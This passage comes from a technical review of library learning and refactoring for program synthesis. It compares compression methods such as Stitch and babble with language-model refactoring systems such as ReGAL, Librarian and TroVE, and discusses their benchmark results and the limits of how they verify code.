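$$\bar{U}(A_{??}) = \sum_{e \,\in\, \text{matches}(A_{??})} \text{cost}(e)$$

$A_{??}$ is the partial function and $e$ is a piece of code that it matches. In the example, `2 + ??` matches only 2 + 4 and 2 + 1, which have six symbols in total. If Stitch had already found a function that saved ten symbols, it could skip every function beginning with `2 +`. This method, called branch and bound, skips most of the search without losing the best function.

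Stitch also discards a function if one of its arguments has the same value everywhere, since that value could be part of the body. In rare cases this rule discards a slightly better function, but Bowers and colleagues never saw it change the result. When they turned the rule off, Stitch ran out of memory on five of eight large collections. Without the upper limit on savings, Stitch had to examine 12 to 208 times as many candidates.

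Stitch finds the best single function, rewrites the corpus with it, and repeats, so later functions can call earlier ones. This does not guarantee the best library, because two functions chosen together might save more than two chosen one after the other.

### Speed and memory

Bowers and colleagues compared Stitch with DreamCoder's compression algorithm on solutions from DreamCoder's own experiments with lists, text, drawings, towers and physics. Both ran on the same machine, but DreamCoder could use eight processors and Stitch only one. Stitch learned the same number of functions as DreamCoder at each step. It found a function and rewrote the programs in tens of milliseconds, 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder, and used less than a hundredth of the memory.

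Stitch compressed the programs at least as well as DreamCoder in every test on text, drawings, towers and physics. On lists it usually did better, but it sometimes did worse because it cannot discover functions such as `map` when the programs need rewriting first. The comparison used plain program size, which Stitch optimizes directly, whereas DreamCoder normally weights functions by their learned probabilities. A faster compression step lets a system consolidate more often or from more solutions, but the comparison measured only that step, so it doesn't show that the acting agent solves more tasks.

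A second experiment used eight collections of 250 programs for technical drawings and block towers. Average program length ranged from 76 to 189 symbols across the collections. Stitch learned up to ten functions from 80% of each collection, and Bowers and colleagues then used them to rewrite the other 20%. Averaged over 50 random splits, these unseen programs became 2.6 to 11.6 times shorter, and the programs Stitch had learned from shrank only slightly more. Learning took between a quarter of a second and 77 seconds and used less than 1 GB of memory. DreamCoder's algorithm found no functions in several hours with 256 GB.

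The close match between old and new programs is good evidence that the functions generalize within each collection. However, the collections' creators deliberately gave the programs shared, layered structure, and Bowers and colleagues acknowledge that the programs are much smaller than real codebases.

ReLay tests library learning on programs that weren't written for that purpose. Chu and colleagues collected 1,050 hand-drawn circuit layouts and used a decompiler to turn them into code. On held-out layouts, the library reduced the number of tokens by 69% to 80%, and learned functions made up 53% to 66% of the calls that build the layout. This suggests that circuit designers reuse patterns often enough for compression to find functions that are useful in new designs.

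Chu and colleagues also gave four language models 43 new layout tasks. The three stronger models completed 95%, 93% and 77% of them with ReLay's library, and 98%, 93% and 79% when they wrote the geometry directly. The library didn't raise their completion rates, but it cut the cost per completed task by 64% to 77%. The weakest model, a small one that runs on a single graphics processor, completed 58% with the library and 5% without it. This comparison covers the entire library, which includes hand-written functions, so it can't show how much the learned ones contributed.

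### Matching code that means the same

Stitch compares programs by their form. Bowers and colleagues give the example of 2 × 8 and 7 × 2, which a human programmer would recognize as doubling. Stitch would miss this because the 2 is in a different position in each expression.

*babble* (Cao, Kunkel and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem by letting the user supply equations that hold in the domain, such as X + Y = Y + X. It uses the equations to find all the equivalent forms of every program and stores them in an *e-graph*, which groups expressions with the same meaning. Larger expressions refer to groups instead of individual expressions, so the e-graph can represent a huge or even infinite number of programs. An e-graph resembles a version space, but it can use any equation the user provides, while DreamCoder's version space contains only rewrites that come from running evaluation backwards.

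To propose functions, babble uses *anti-unification*, which finds the most specific pattern that fits two expressions. One of Cao and colleagues' examples compares a hexagon with an octagon of twice the scale:

```text
scale(repRot(side(6), 6, 2π/6), 1)
scale(repRot(side(8), 8, 2π/8), 2)

scale(repRot(side(X), X, 2π/X), Y)
```

`repRot` draws a side repeatedly while rotating it. The comparison starts at the outermost operation and works inwards, keeping whatever is the same in both lines. Where the lines differ, it inserts a variable, and it reuses that variable wherever the same pair of values appears again. So the 6 and 8 become X in all three places, and the 1 and 2 become Y. The result is a function that draws a regular polygon of any size.

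The search considers only patterns like this one. A more specific pattern would fit only one of the two shapes and save nothing. A more general one, with a separate variable for the angle, would fit the same shapes but need an extra argument. Cao and colleagues note that this restriction could in theory exclude the best function, but it worked well in their tests.

In practice, the hexagon's code may omit the instruction to scale by 1, since it has no effect. Cao and colleagues show the effect of removing such redundant steps from a set of three drawings, measuring program size in *nodes*, one for each operation, number or variable. With the steps included, the set had 208 nodes and compressed to 72. Without them, it had 196, but a tool that compares form alone could compress it only to 81, because the common pattern was no longer visible. Given the equation that any figure equals itself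 scaled by 1, babble compressed the shorter version to 72 as well.

The effect was similar on four collections of 250 drawing programs each, the same ones that Bowers and colleagues used:

| Collection | Original size (nodes) | Compressed without equations | Compressed with equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuts and bolts | 19,009 | 2,059 | 1,744 |
| Nuts and bolts, cleaned | 18,259 | 2,215 | 1,744 |
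| Vehicles | 35,427 | 6,477 | 5,505 |
| Gadgets | 35,713 | 6,798 | 5,037 |
| Furniture | 42,936 | 10,539 | 9,417 |

The cleaned-up nuts-and-bolts programs were shorter than the originals before compression but longer after compression without equations. With equations, both versions compressed to the same size. This matters for a consolidation step because different acting agents, or the same agent on different days, may write the same idea in different ways.

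On DreamCoder's solutions, babble compressed better than DreamCoder and ran 10 to 100 times faster. It used one processor core, while the DreamCoder figures came from earlier runs on eight cores of a faster processor. Stitch's speedup over DreamCoder is about a hundred times greater than babble's, but babble chooses a set of functions together. Its choice is approximate because it keeps only the most promising combinations as it searches.

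Bowers and colleagues also tested a prototype that combined the two approaches. It applied a single backward step, as DreamCoder does, and then searched as Stitch does. It found five standard functions, including `map` and `filter`, in 51 minutes, while DreamCoder's algorithm needed about two and a half days. A small amount of rewriting may therefore expose much of the shared code, but the prototype handled only this one kind of rewriting and could not guarantee finding the best function.

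Someone has to write the equations, and Cao and colleagues used between 7 and 17 for each domain. Equations work best in fields with simple, well-known rules, such as arithmetic and geometry. Hernandez Cano and colleagues mention a 2026 study that used e-graphs to find recurring patterns in jazz harmony, which also has established rules. Few such rules exist for ordinary software that reads files or calls web services. A tool of this kind can connect two programs that reach the same result by different algorithms only if its equations can turn one into the other.

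### Short code can be hard to read

*MathDSL* (Anupam, Bowers and colleagues, 2024) used DreamCoder with Stitch to solve linear equations. The system solved 90.7% of 86 test equations, so its functions were clearly useful to the search program, but they were much harder for a person to understand. One function, which turns Ax + B = C into x = (C − B)/A, consists of twelve nested operations, such as rotating or swapping parts of the equation's tree. It uses bare numbers to indicate the positions and has no name to explain its purpose.

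The same project found a similar problem with its measure of how concise a solution is. A solution that jumps from Ax + B = C to the answer scores about as well as one that first shows Ax = C − B, although students may find the longer version easier to follow. Anupam and colleagues reply that unpacking the function recovers the missing steps.

Readability matters more when the acting agent is a language model. DreamCoder's search uses only a function's type and probability, but a language model has to work out what a function does from its name, documentation or code. LILO therefore adds names and documentation to Stitch's functions. Chu and colleagues instead allow a function into the library only if it has at most eight arguments and at least three programs from three independent design groups use it.

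### Compressing instructions instead of code

Shortening written instructions can change what an agent does, and this is harder to check than whether refactored code still behaves the same. *SkillZip* (2026) applies description length to skills written as text and adds two restrictions. It must not merge two identical-looking instructions if they apply under incompatible conditions, and it must not delete a rule just because it appears only once.

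The second restriction shows a weakness of using frequency to measure value. A warning never to overwrite a customer's files might appear only once in a long set of instructions and still be the most important line. A rule based on repetition gives no reason to make that line easy to find or reuse.

### Past tasks and future tasks

Compression measures how useful a function would have been for past solutions. This is a reasonable guide to its future usefulness if new tasks resemble past ones, as they did in the tests on unseen drawings and layouts, but it may fail if the tasks change over time.

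Hernandez Cano and colleagues separate the two goals. They measure the value of a set of helper functions $\mathcal{H}$ on a set of programs $\mathcal{P}$ as

$$\text{CU}(\mathcal{H}, \mathcal{P}) = \sum_{h \in \mathcal{H}} |h| \cdot \text{occ}(h, \mathcal{P})$$

where $|h|$ is the size of a helper and $\text{occ}(h, \mathcal{P})$ is the number of programs that contain it, leaving out cases where it is only part of another helper. Existing algorithms maximize a measure of this kind over the programs found so far. The alternative, which they call prospective compression, is to maximize its expected value over all programs, including those still to come:

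$$\mathcal{H}^* = \underset{\mathcal{H}}{\arg\max}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\text{CU}(\mathcal{H}, \mathcal{P}^*)\big]$$

$\mathcal{P}^*$ is the full set of past and future solutions, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over what the learner predicts may come next, given the tasks so far.

They tested which goal better describes human choices. Sixty people built black-and-white patterns from a few basic shapes and operations, and could save any intermediate result as a helper for later patterns. In one experiment, where each new pattern extended an earlier one, helpers chosen to compress past patterns were nearly as good as those chosen with full knowledge of the series. The helpers people chose were also nearly as good.

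In the other experiment, the patterns came in groups of four built around the same hidden part. When such a part has appeared only once, past compression gives no reason to prefer it to a larger fragment that will never appear again. The helpers people chose compressed the whole series better than those chosen by past compression and those written by GPT-5.2, even when the model was given all earlier tasks and solutions.

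The result needs some caution because Hernandez Cano and colleagues designed the second series so that compressing past tasks would work badly, and real tasks may not change in this way. They also pooled the choices of 30 people and kept the most common helpers, which removes individual mistakes, while the compression algorithm had no such benefit. They did not build an algorithm that predicts future tasks, so the experiment shows that better choices were possible but not how a consolidation step could make them.

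## Refactoring past solutions with a language model

Compression algorithms work well in small formal languages but poorly on ordinary software. A language model trained on a great deal of Python can propose helper functions for ordinary code and give them names that other models can interpret. The rewritten code may not still work, and the proposed function may not be the best one, so systems of this kind check the model's proposals. ReGAL runs every rewritten program and compares the result with the original's. Librarian, a method from 2025, generates several rewrites, rejects those that fail too many tests and keeps the one with the shortest description length.

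### Grouping and ordering the programs

ReGAL starts with pairs of queries and programs that solve them. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues used 200 pairs for LOGO, a drawing language whose commands steer a pen. A LOGO query might be "three small triangles in a row", and its program draws that picture. They also used 66 pairs for date questions and 190 for TextCraft, a text game about crafting Minecraft objects from recipes.

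The model can find what programs share only if it processes similar ones together. ReGAL therefore converts each query into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and groups queries whose embeddings are close. It then forms batches of five programs for LOGO, three for dates and four for TextCraft. When Stengel-Eskin and colleagues varied the batch size on the date questions, accuracy rose and fell without a steady trend. It was highest with three programs per batch, and five was a close second.

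ReGAL sorts the batches from easy to hard, using average query length as a rough measure of difficulty. A program that draws one pentagon should therefore come before one that arranges several pentagons in a circle. By the time ReGAL reaches the harder program, the library may already have a function for drawing a pentagon.

For LOGO, GPT-3.5 also adds comments that link each part of a program to a part of its query. ReGAL checks that the commented program still gives the same result.

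### Proposing and checking helper functions

GPT-3.5 receives one batch at a time, along with the functions already in the library. The prompt contains instructions to write shared helper functions with general parameters and informative names, and to use them to make the programs as short as possible. Voyager's prompt has similar instructions, but its model receives only one task at a time.

ReGAL then runs each rewritten program and its original. If the results match, it adds the new helper functions to the library and keeps the rewritten program as an example of how to use them. If they differ, ReGAL prompts GPT-3.5 to try again, giving it the failed program, its helper functions and any error message or output. For LOGO, the prompt leaves out the output because it is an image. ReGAL also records failures for later editing.

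This check takes little compute because each program takes no input and produces one result, but that also makes it weak. A date script rewritten to print the correct date without calculating it would pass. A match on one program shows that a function works for that program, but evidence that it generalizes must come from other programs that call it. Comparing outputs also preserves any mistakes in the originals, so Stengel-Eskin and colleagues removed incorrect programs from the model-written training sets before they began.

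### Editing a triangle function

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues give the example of a function, `draw_triangle()`, that contains a fixed value for a small size. Written out in code, the problem and its repair could look like this:

```python
# First version, written for a small triangle
def draw_triangle():
    for i in range(3):
        forward(2)
        left(120)

draw_triangle()      # "a small triangle": matches the original
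draw_triangle()      # "a medium triangle": too small, so it fails

# Edited version
def draw_triangle(size):
    for i in range(3):
        forward(size)
        left(120)

draw_triangle(2)     # "a small triangle": matches
draw_triangle(4)     # "a medium triangle": matches
```

The first version passes because the only program that uses it draws a small triangle. The fault appears when the model uses the function in a program for a medium triangle. A retry might repair that program without changing the function, so ReGAL also revisits the library after every five batches. It shows GPT-3.5 each function with examples of programs where the function succeeded and where it failed. The model has to explain the failures before it proposes a new version, and the prompt suggests replacing fixed values with parameters.

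ReGAL reruns the stored programs with the edited function and accepts the edit only if more of them pass. In this example, the number of passing programs rises from one to two. The edited function needs an argument that the old one didn't, so ReGAL also prompts the model to update the programs that call it.

Editing doesn't always produce a general function. One of the most used functions in the final LOGO library was `draw_small_5gon()`, which draws a pentagon of one fixed size and is less general than the polygon pattern babble found. But a model given the phrase "a small 5 gon" can match it directly to `draw_small_5gon()` without working out an angle or a length. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues consider this kind of matching one of the main benefits of a library, and it may favour narrower functions than compression would.

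If a function keeps failing, ReGAL removes it. Each function has a score

$$s = |P| - \sum_{p \in F} \frac{1}{n_p}$$

where $P$ is the set of programs that use the function and pass, $F$ is the set that use it and fail, and $n_p$ is the number of helper functions in the failed program $p$. A failure counts for less when a program calls several functions, since any of them could be at fault. Suppose a function appears in two programs that pass and three that fail. If two of the failures use no other helper function and the third uses three in all, the score is 2 − (1 + 1 + 1/3), or −1/3. ReGAL deletes functions with a score below 0 once programs have used them often enough. Unlike TroVE's usage threshold, this rule removes functions that seem to cause errors.

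### Giving the library to another model

An acting agent uses the finished library to answer new queries one at a time. The agent's prompt contains up to 20 helper functions that seem relevant and ten examples of solved queries, five that use helper functions and five that use only primitives. The agent needs both kinds of example because helper functions can't handle every query on their own.

The prompt also includes an instruction for the agent to consider which functions might be relevant before it writes any code. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that the agent rarely used the library without this instruction.

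### ReGAL's results

The baseline agent retrieved its examples from the same original programs that ReGAL had refactored. It also saw ten examples, all written with primitives. The next table gives the percentage of test queries each model solved without and with the library, averaged over three runs. CodeLlama and Lemur are openly available models, and the number after each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. MATH here means easy algebra problems, and TabMWP consists of word problems about tables.

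| Model | LOGO | Date | TextCraft | MATH | TabMWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 34.5 → 34.5 | 52.4 → 55.2 | 12.8 → 16.7 | 6.8 → 17.6 | 16.7 → 27.7 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 45.6 → 57.1 | 42.8 → 68.9 | 18.8 → 26.9 | 14.0 → 17.6 | 29.1 → 27.9 |
| CodeLlama-34B | 50.2 → 50.8 | 47.2 → 68.5 | 22.2 → 30.8 | 14.9 → 22.5 | 19.4 → 27.0 |
| Lemur-70B | 44.1 → 56.8 | 68.2 → 70.5 | 15.7 → 23.5 | 14.0 → 13.1 | 27.5 → 25.7 |
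| GPT-3.5 | 36.9 → 49.3 | 88.9 → 90.2 | 15.4 → 18.4 | 43.2 → 55.4 | 87.4 → 89.2 |

Accuracy rose in 21 of the 25 combinations. CodeLlama-13B gained 11.5 percentage points on LOGO, 26.1 on dates and 8.1 on TextCraft. On LOGO, the smaller CodeLlama-7B did not improve and the larger CodeLlama-34B barely did. With the library, CodeLlama-13B did slightly worse on TabMWP, and Lemur did slightly worse on both kinds of mathematics problem. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues report that Lemur's two declines are within the margin of error and that it often produced no output on these problems.

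The largest gain, 26 points for CodeLlama-13B on date questions, may come partly from an unusually poor baseline, because without the library the model solved fewer of these questions than the smaller CodeLlama-7B. The test sets were also small. TextCraft had 77 test tasks, so a gain of 8.1 points means about six more solved.

GPT-3.5 gained about 12 points on LOGO and on MATH from the library it wrote itself, so the library's benefit can't come entirely from giving smaller models a stronger model's knowledge, though that may explain part of the smaller models' gains.

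In the comparison, ReGAL and the baseline had the same number of examples, but not the same prompt length or total computation. ReGAL's prompt also contained the helper functions, and building the library took many GPT-3.5 calls that had no equivalent in the baseline. A later section discusses Li and Ellis's comparison with ReGAL and whether such gains come from reuse.

### What ReGAL's stages contributed

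To test the parts of the method, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues removed one at a time and measured CodeLlama-13B's accuracy on development sets, which are separate from the test sets:

| Version | LOGO | Date | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ReGAL | 55.0 | 77.0 | 34.1 |
| No retries | 48.3 | 51.9 | 30.4 |
| Random order of batches | 36.3 | 56.6 | 28.8 |
| No pruning | 52.0 | 65.5 | 25.3 |
| No editing | 53.3 | 69.6 | 27.4 |

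On LOGO, the order of the batches mattered most, and randomizing it lowered performance by 18.7 points. On dates, removing retries lowered performance by 25.1 points. Each successful retry adds a worked example for the acting agent as well as extra functions. On TextCraft, pruning and editing mattered more than batch order or retries. A consolidation step that only proposes and verifies functions would therefore have missed much of the benefit in at least one domain.

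The LOGO score with a random order, 36.3%, is also lower than the 45.6% that the same model reached on the test set without a library. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of queries, but it suggests that a badly built library can be worse than having no library.

### Where the library helped and where it hurt

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined the LOGO queries that CodeLlama-13B solved only with the library or only without it. In 25 cases, only the agent with the library was correct. The baseline drew the shape itself wrongly in nine of these and made an error in the surrounding reasoning in the other 16, for example by failing to place a shape correctly inside a loop. Having a function for the shape seems to have left the model with less to work out, which made mistakes elsewhere less likely.

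In 13 cases, only the baseline was correct. Seven failures came from errors in the code that connects the helper functions, such as a wrong primitive or loop. In four, the agent called a function that didn't exist or used the wrong one. The checker rejected the last two programs even though they were acceptable, including one that put a hexagon to the left of a square when the reference picture had the hexagon on the right.

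The seven failures in connecting code suggest that dividing the examples hurt the agent with the library. It was given only five programs written in primitives, while the baseline was given ten, so it had fewer to learn from when no helper function fitted.

### Objects that were not in the training set

A harder test used TextCraft objects that never appeared in training, so if a test task asked for a fence, no training task had asked for one. There were 100 training, 20 development and 76 test tasks, and the development tasks also involved unfamiliar objects.

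| Agent | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Primitives only | 7.8% |
| ReGAL library from the training tasks | 11.4% |
| Same library, pruned on the development tasks | 14.9% |
| Library revised on the development tasks with all stages | 17.2% |

The unchanged library still helped, which is some evidence that its functions were useful for objects other than the ones they came from. TextCraft's helper functions suit this kind of transfer. One of them, `craft_object_with_ingredients`, checks which ingredients the player already has, fetches the missing ones and then crafts whatever object it receives as an argument.

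Pruning raised the score by 3.5 points without adding any functions, so some of the functions learned in training were evidently lowering it. Revising the library on the development tasks added another 2.3 points.

The four percentages correspond to only about 6, 9, 11 and 13 of the 76 tasks. The pruned and revised versions also learned from 20 extra tasks, and the table includes no baseline that could use those tasks as examples. The fairest comparison is therefore between 7.8% and 11.4%, a difference of about three tasks.

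### Librarian chooses among several refactorings

ReGAL accepts a refactoring that works, even if another would have produced a better library. *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (Kovačič, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduces Librarian, a method that generates several refactorings and chooses between them. It also introduces MiniCode, a benchmark in which a system must rewrite a collection of separate programs around one shared library.

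Librarian groups programs by how they work instead of by the problem they solve. A language model summarizes each program, and Librarian clusters the embeddings of these summaries. This suits programming contests, where problem descriptions often don't make clear which algorithm is needed. Two problems about roads and parcels may need different algorithms, and problems with unrelated stories may need the same one. Kovačič and colleagues clustered 4,596 contest solutions by code summary and by problem description, then compared the clusters with the topic labels that came with the problems. The clusters based on code summaries were more consistent in topic at every number of clusters they tried.

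Within a cluster, Librarian takes three programs at a time and looks up functions in the library that might help. It then asks OpenAI's o4-mini for $K$ different refactorings, with $K = 8$ in the main experiment, and scores each one:

$$\ell(\mathcal{L}, \{\rho'_n\}) = \begin{cases} -\log p_{\text{LM}}(\mathcal{L}) + \displaystyle\sum_n -\log p_{\text{LM}}(\rho'_n \mid \mathcal{L}) & \text{if } \tau(\rho'_n) \ge \tau(\rho_n) \text{ for every } n \\[6pt] \infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

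Here $\rho_n$ is an original program, $\rho'_n$ is its rewritten version and $\mathcal{L}$ is the library. $\tau$ (tau) is the share of a program's unit tests that it passes. A *unit test* runs a piece of code on a chosen input and checks the result. If any rewritten program passes a smaller share than its original, the score is infinite and Librarian rejects the whole refactoring. It picks the refactoring with the lowest score from the rest and adds the new functions to the library. If it rejects them all, it keeps the original programs.

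The upper line is a description length, but $p_{\text{LM}}$ comes from a language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, which predicts the program's text one token at a time, given the library. Code that looks like what a programmer would write is easy to predict, so it counts as short, while an obscure trick counts as long even if it takes few characters. Kovačič and colleagues wanted to avoid rewarding "code golf", a game in which programmers write the shortest program possible, even if it is hard to read.

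In one example, three contest problems involve finding short routes. The chosen refactoring has general functions for reading input, finding shortest paths and reconstructing a route, and leaves the unusual part of each problem in that problem's own program. A rejected version also has a shortest-path function but moves the unusual parts into the library as `dijkstra_special` and `compute_min_moves_opposite_parity`. These two functions make the main programs very short, but few other problems could use them.

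Kovačič and colleagues also checked the score against human preferences. In the first version of the paper, four of the authors compared pairs of refactorings without knowing the scores, and their choices agreed best with description length. The revised version of *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* reports a larger study with 14 participants and 129 judgements. Participants tended to prefer description length to a plain token count, and both to the Maintainability Index, a traditional measure of software quality. Only the preference for description length over the Maintainability Index was statistically significant.

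### Results on contest programs

After refactoring, the contest programs passed 90.67% of their tests, 6.33 percentage points more than the originals. The total description length fell to 53% of the original and the number of tokens to 66%. Libraries had about 10 functions on average, each used about 5.17 times. The pass rate could rise because some of the original solutions had faults, and Librarian's rule allowed rewrites that fixed them.

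The 2025 text is inconsistent about the number of collections. Its table of statistics lists 300 programs in 30 collections, but the body describes collections of 30 programs and main results averaged over ten collections. One passage gives the number as six. The 30 in the table is probably the size of a collection, since 300 programs in groups of 30 make ten collections and the revised version lists ten tasks.

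About 38% of the functions had only one use, so Stitch would reject them. Kovačič and colleagues defend them by noting that human programmers also write single-use functions when this makes a program clearer. That is a good reason to keep such a function in its original program, but a weaker reason to put it in a shared library, where it takes up space and has not yet helped with another task.

Kovačič and colleagues also gave the contest collections to coding agents, with these results:

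| System | Tests passed | Description length | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original programs | 82.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 3.7 | 93.9% | 107% | 140% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4 | 84.4% | 77% | 99% |
| Codex with codex-mini | 82.0% | 87% | 102% |
| Librarian with o4-mini | 90.7% | 53% | 66% |

Librarian's row covers ten collections and the others cover eight, so small differences between rows mean little. The paper's text gives Sonnet 3.7's pass rate as 82.5%, lower than Librarian's, but the detailed results for the eight collections average 93.9%, which is higher. Whichever figure is right, Sonnet 3.7 made the code considerably longer.

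The codex-mini row suggests that description length may overstate Librarian's improvement. In all eight collections, codex-mini's programs passed the same share of tests as the originals and had the same number of possible paths through the code. They were about 230 tokens longer per collection, or eight per program, which is roughly the length of an import line. Codex-mini seems to have changed almost nothing, yet the description length fell by 13%. This may be because Qwen predicts a program better after reading any related code, whether or not the program uses it. Librarian's programs do have a third fewer tokens than the originals, so they really are shorter.

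### Did the libraries help with new tasks?

Shortening old programs doesn't necessarily help a model write new ones, so Kovačič and colleagues tested this on ReGAL's LOGO and date tasks. They kept ReGAL's way of clustering queries but generated five refactorings for each batch and chose the one with the shortest description length. GPT-3.5 then solved 69.9% of new LOGO queries, compared with 49.3% for ReGAL, and 94.7% of new date questions, compared with 90.2%.

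The gain on LOGO is larger than ReGAL's own gain over primitives. This supports spending more effort on consolidation, but it doesn't show how much choosing by description length contributed, because no version chose among the five at random. The ReGAL figures are also identical to those from 2024. If Kovačič and colleagues took them from the earlier paper without rerunning ReGAL, a change in GPT-3.5 between the two experiments could explain part of the difference.

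### Whole repositories

A repository is the full set of files in a software project. The first version of MiniCode included repositories that language models wrote for it. A model invented an idea for a library, then imagined several users with different needs and wrote a repository for each user. Small repositories had about 200 lines of code and large ones about 6,400. The agents had to move the code that the repositories had in common into a shared library without breaking any tests.

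The coding agents did badly at refactoring repositories. On five collections of small repositories, Claude Code made the code 2.5 to 9 times longer by description length. When Claude Code wrote the plan and Codex carried it out, the result was still 1.9 to 3.1 times longer. Each arrangement also broke one of the five collections so badly that it passed no tests. On ten collections of two large repositories each, every refactoring increased the description length, by 30% to 90% with Sonnet 3.7 and 22% to 115% with Sonnet 4. Most of the refactored code still passed all its tests. Because of these results, Kovačič and colleagues didn't try the full Librarian method on repositories.

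Some agents wrote a plan and then ignored it, or stopped before they had covered all the programs. In one case, Claude Code imported a function from the shared library and then wrote the same function again underneath. The investment problem may also explain why agents were reluctant to edit. Kovačič and colleagues suggest that because the original code already passes every test, an agent trained only to produce correct code has nothing to gain by changing it.

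The revised benchmark replaces the invented repositories with real files from Transformers and Diffusers, two widely used Hugging Face libraries that contain many similar AI models. This time, Claude Code produced 15 candidate refactorings for each group of five files, and Librarian chose among them. On ten Transformers files, description length fell to 67.2% of the original, and the code still passed the project's integration tests. Each candidate took about half an hour to generate and test, so 15 would take about seven and a half hours if run one after another.

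A library learned from five of these files also reduced the description length of another group to 73%, with an average of three calls per function. This is better evidence of reuse than compression of the files the library came from. However, it only tests rewriting existing programs, not whether an agent writes new ones more successfully. The revised experiment also used both different code and more candidates, so the change from failure to success has several possible causes.

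### What the checks can miss

Tests catch many errors, but a refactoring can pass all of them and still change what a program does. Librarian's first rule would also have accepted a program that fixed one failing test and broke another, because the rule compared the share of tests passed. The revised rule requires a rewritten program to pass every test that the original passed.

Tests can only cover the inputs that someone thought to include. *Differential fuzzing* runs the old and new versions on many automatically generated inputs and compares the results. *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (2026) found that 19% to 35% of refactorings by language models changed a program's behaviour. Existing tests missed about 21% of these, so roughly 4% to 7% of all the refactorings changed behaviour without being caught by those tests.

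An error in a shared library function is more serious than one in a single program because every later solution that calls the function inherits it. In *Prefactory*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2026) use both a project's tests and generated comparisons to check refactorings that replace hand-written code with calls to existing library functions. They also point out that such replaceable code is hard to find because it may behave like a library function without looking like it. Equal behaviour on generated inputs doesn't prove that two functions are equivalent, but it is a much stronger check than one matching output.

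### Results from 2026

More recent coding agents are good at carrying out a refactoring that someone has described, but worse at deciding what to refactor. *CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler et al., 2026) collected large refactorings made by human developers and tested whether agents could reproduce them. With detailed instructions, the best agent's changes matched the human ones 69.6% of the time by the benchmark's measure. When the agents knew only which general area to improve, the best result was 7.9%, from GPT-5.2.

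A low match doesn't necessarily mean that the agent chose badly, since there may be several good ways to reorganize the same code. But *CodeTaste* also reports that agents often took shortcuts instead of making large changes. A separate planning stage raised GPT-5.2's score to 15.1%, which suggests that it helps to choose a refactoring before carrying it out.

*Super Library Agent* (2026) tested Librarian in a setting closer to everyday software development, where a system writes and maintains several applications together. Librarian made little difference there, so its success on contest solutions doesn't automatically carry over to larger programs. The applications scored an average of 0.459 for working features with Librarian and 0.469 without a library, a gap much smaller than the variation between groups of applications. They averaged about 6,550 lines of code with Librarian and 6,580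 without. The paper's new method scored 0.481 and averaged about 6,250 lines, a reduction of 5%.

The quality of a library can also vary from one attempt to the next. In *From Abstraction to Action* (2026), language models turned written instructions into code that acts on a board. A library written by people had helped considerably, so the next experiment had a language model build its own. The model identified useful functions, wrote them and documented them for other models. Some of the resulting libraries were strong, but others built with the same settings did worse than a minimal set of basic functions. In one case, a single mistake in a basic part of the design made the library worse than having none. Working through the examples in batches produced many more functions than working without batches, but larger libraries did not perform better.

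## Pruning, naming and retrieving library functions

A stored function is useful only if the acting agent can find it in the library and tell what it does. Some systems keep the library small by deleting functions that solutions rarely use. Others put more effort into names and descriptions, or show the agent only the functions that seem relevant to its task.

### How TroVE fills its library

TroVE starts with an empty library and prompts the model in three ways for each question. With the first prompt, the model solves the question using functions from the library. With the second, it writes a new function along with the solution if the function seems useful for other questions. With the third, it uses only primitives. The model gives five responses to each prompt, 15 in all. In early tests, Wang and colleagues let the model choose one prompt for each question, and the results were much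 worse.

TroVE then discards the programs that crash, finds the most common answer among the rest, and picks the program that reaches it in the fewest operations. For example, if ten programs run and six print 42, TroVE picks the one of those six with the fewest operations. If the chosen program contains a new function, TroVE adds that function to the library immediately.

None of these steps uses the correct answer, so TroVE needs no labelled examples. But a function can enter the library because several responses made the same mistake.

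The acting agent writes every function, so only the trimming is a separate process.

### The trimming rule

After every 200 questions, TroVE deletes each function with fewer uses than

$$\lambda = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_{10} n$$

where $n$ is the number of questions so far. The threshold rises very slowly, and since uses are whole numbers, it hardly matters that it rises at all:

| Questions so far | Threshold | Uses needed to survive |
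|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.15 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 1.50 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 12,400 | 2.05 | 3 |

Two uses are enough until $n$ passes 10,000, so a fixed threshold of two could replace the logarithm for ten of the 11 datasets in the experiments. The other dataset has 12,578 questions about images.

The rule disadvantages functions created just before a trim. If the solution that introduces a function counts as its first use, a function created on question 200 has one use when the trim comes, and TroVE deletes it before any later solution can call it. A function created on question 201 has 199 more questions in which to gain a second use before the next trim. Wang and colleagues describe no grace period for new functions.

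A function's chance of being reused before the next trim can depend heavily on when it was added. For example, a function might help with one question in 50, and the model might call it whenever it helps. Its chance of a second use before the next trim is 98% if it is added right after a trim, but only 18% if it is added with ten questions to go. The model may write the function again later, but counting each function's uses from the time of its creation would avoid the problem.

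The rule is lenient towards old functions. Two early uses protect a function until question 10,000, even if no solution ever calls it again.

Deleting a function also breaks the earlier solutions that call it. TroVE solves the affected questions again, using the remaining functions or only primitives. Such questions made up less than 5% of each dataset. SpeedRunner can instead keep a function in the library but hide it from the acting agent, as the next section describes.

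### TroVE's library sizes and accuracy

Wang and colleagues compared TroVE with two baselines, all using the 7-billion-parameter version of CodeLlama. One baseline used only primitives. The other wrote new functions for every question but could not share them between questions. The table shows six of the 11 datasets. The first two contain competition mathematics, the next three contain questions about tables, and GQA contains questions about images.

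| Dataset | Accuracy, primitives only | Accuracy, new functions each time | Accuracy, TroVE | Library, new functions each time | Library, TroVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 15% | 22% | 25% | 39 | 10 |
| Intermediate algebra | 5% | 6% | 11% | 82 | 8 |
| TabMWP | 43% | 36% | 47% | 3,175 | 10 |
| WTQ | 20% | 17% | 21% | 537 | 11 |
| HiTab | 9% | 12% | 18% | 31 | 5 |
| GQA | 37% | 16% | 44% | 395 | 7 |

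The libraries are tiny, and some of their entries are existing code. On mathematics questions, the model often just imported a function from SymPy, a Python library for algebra.

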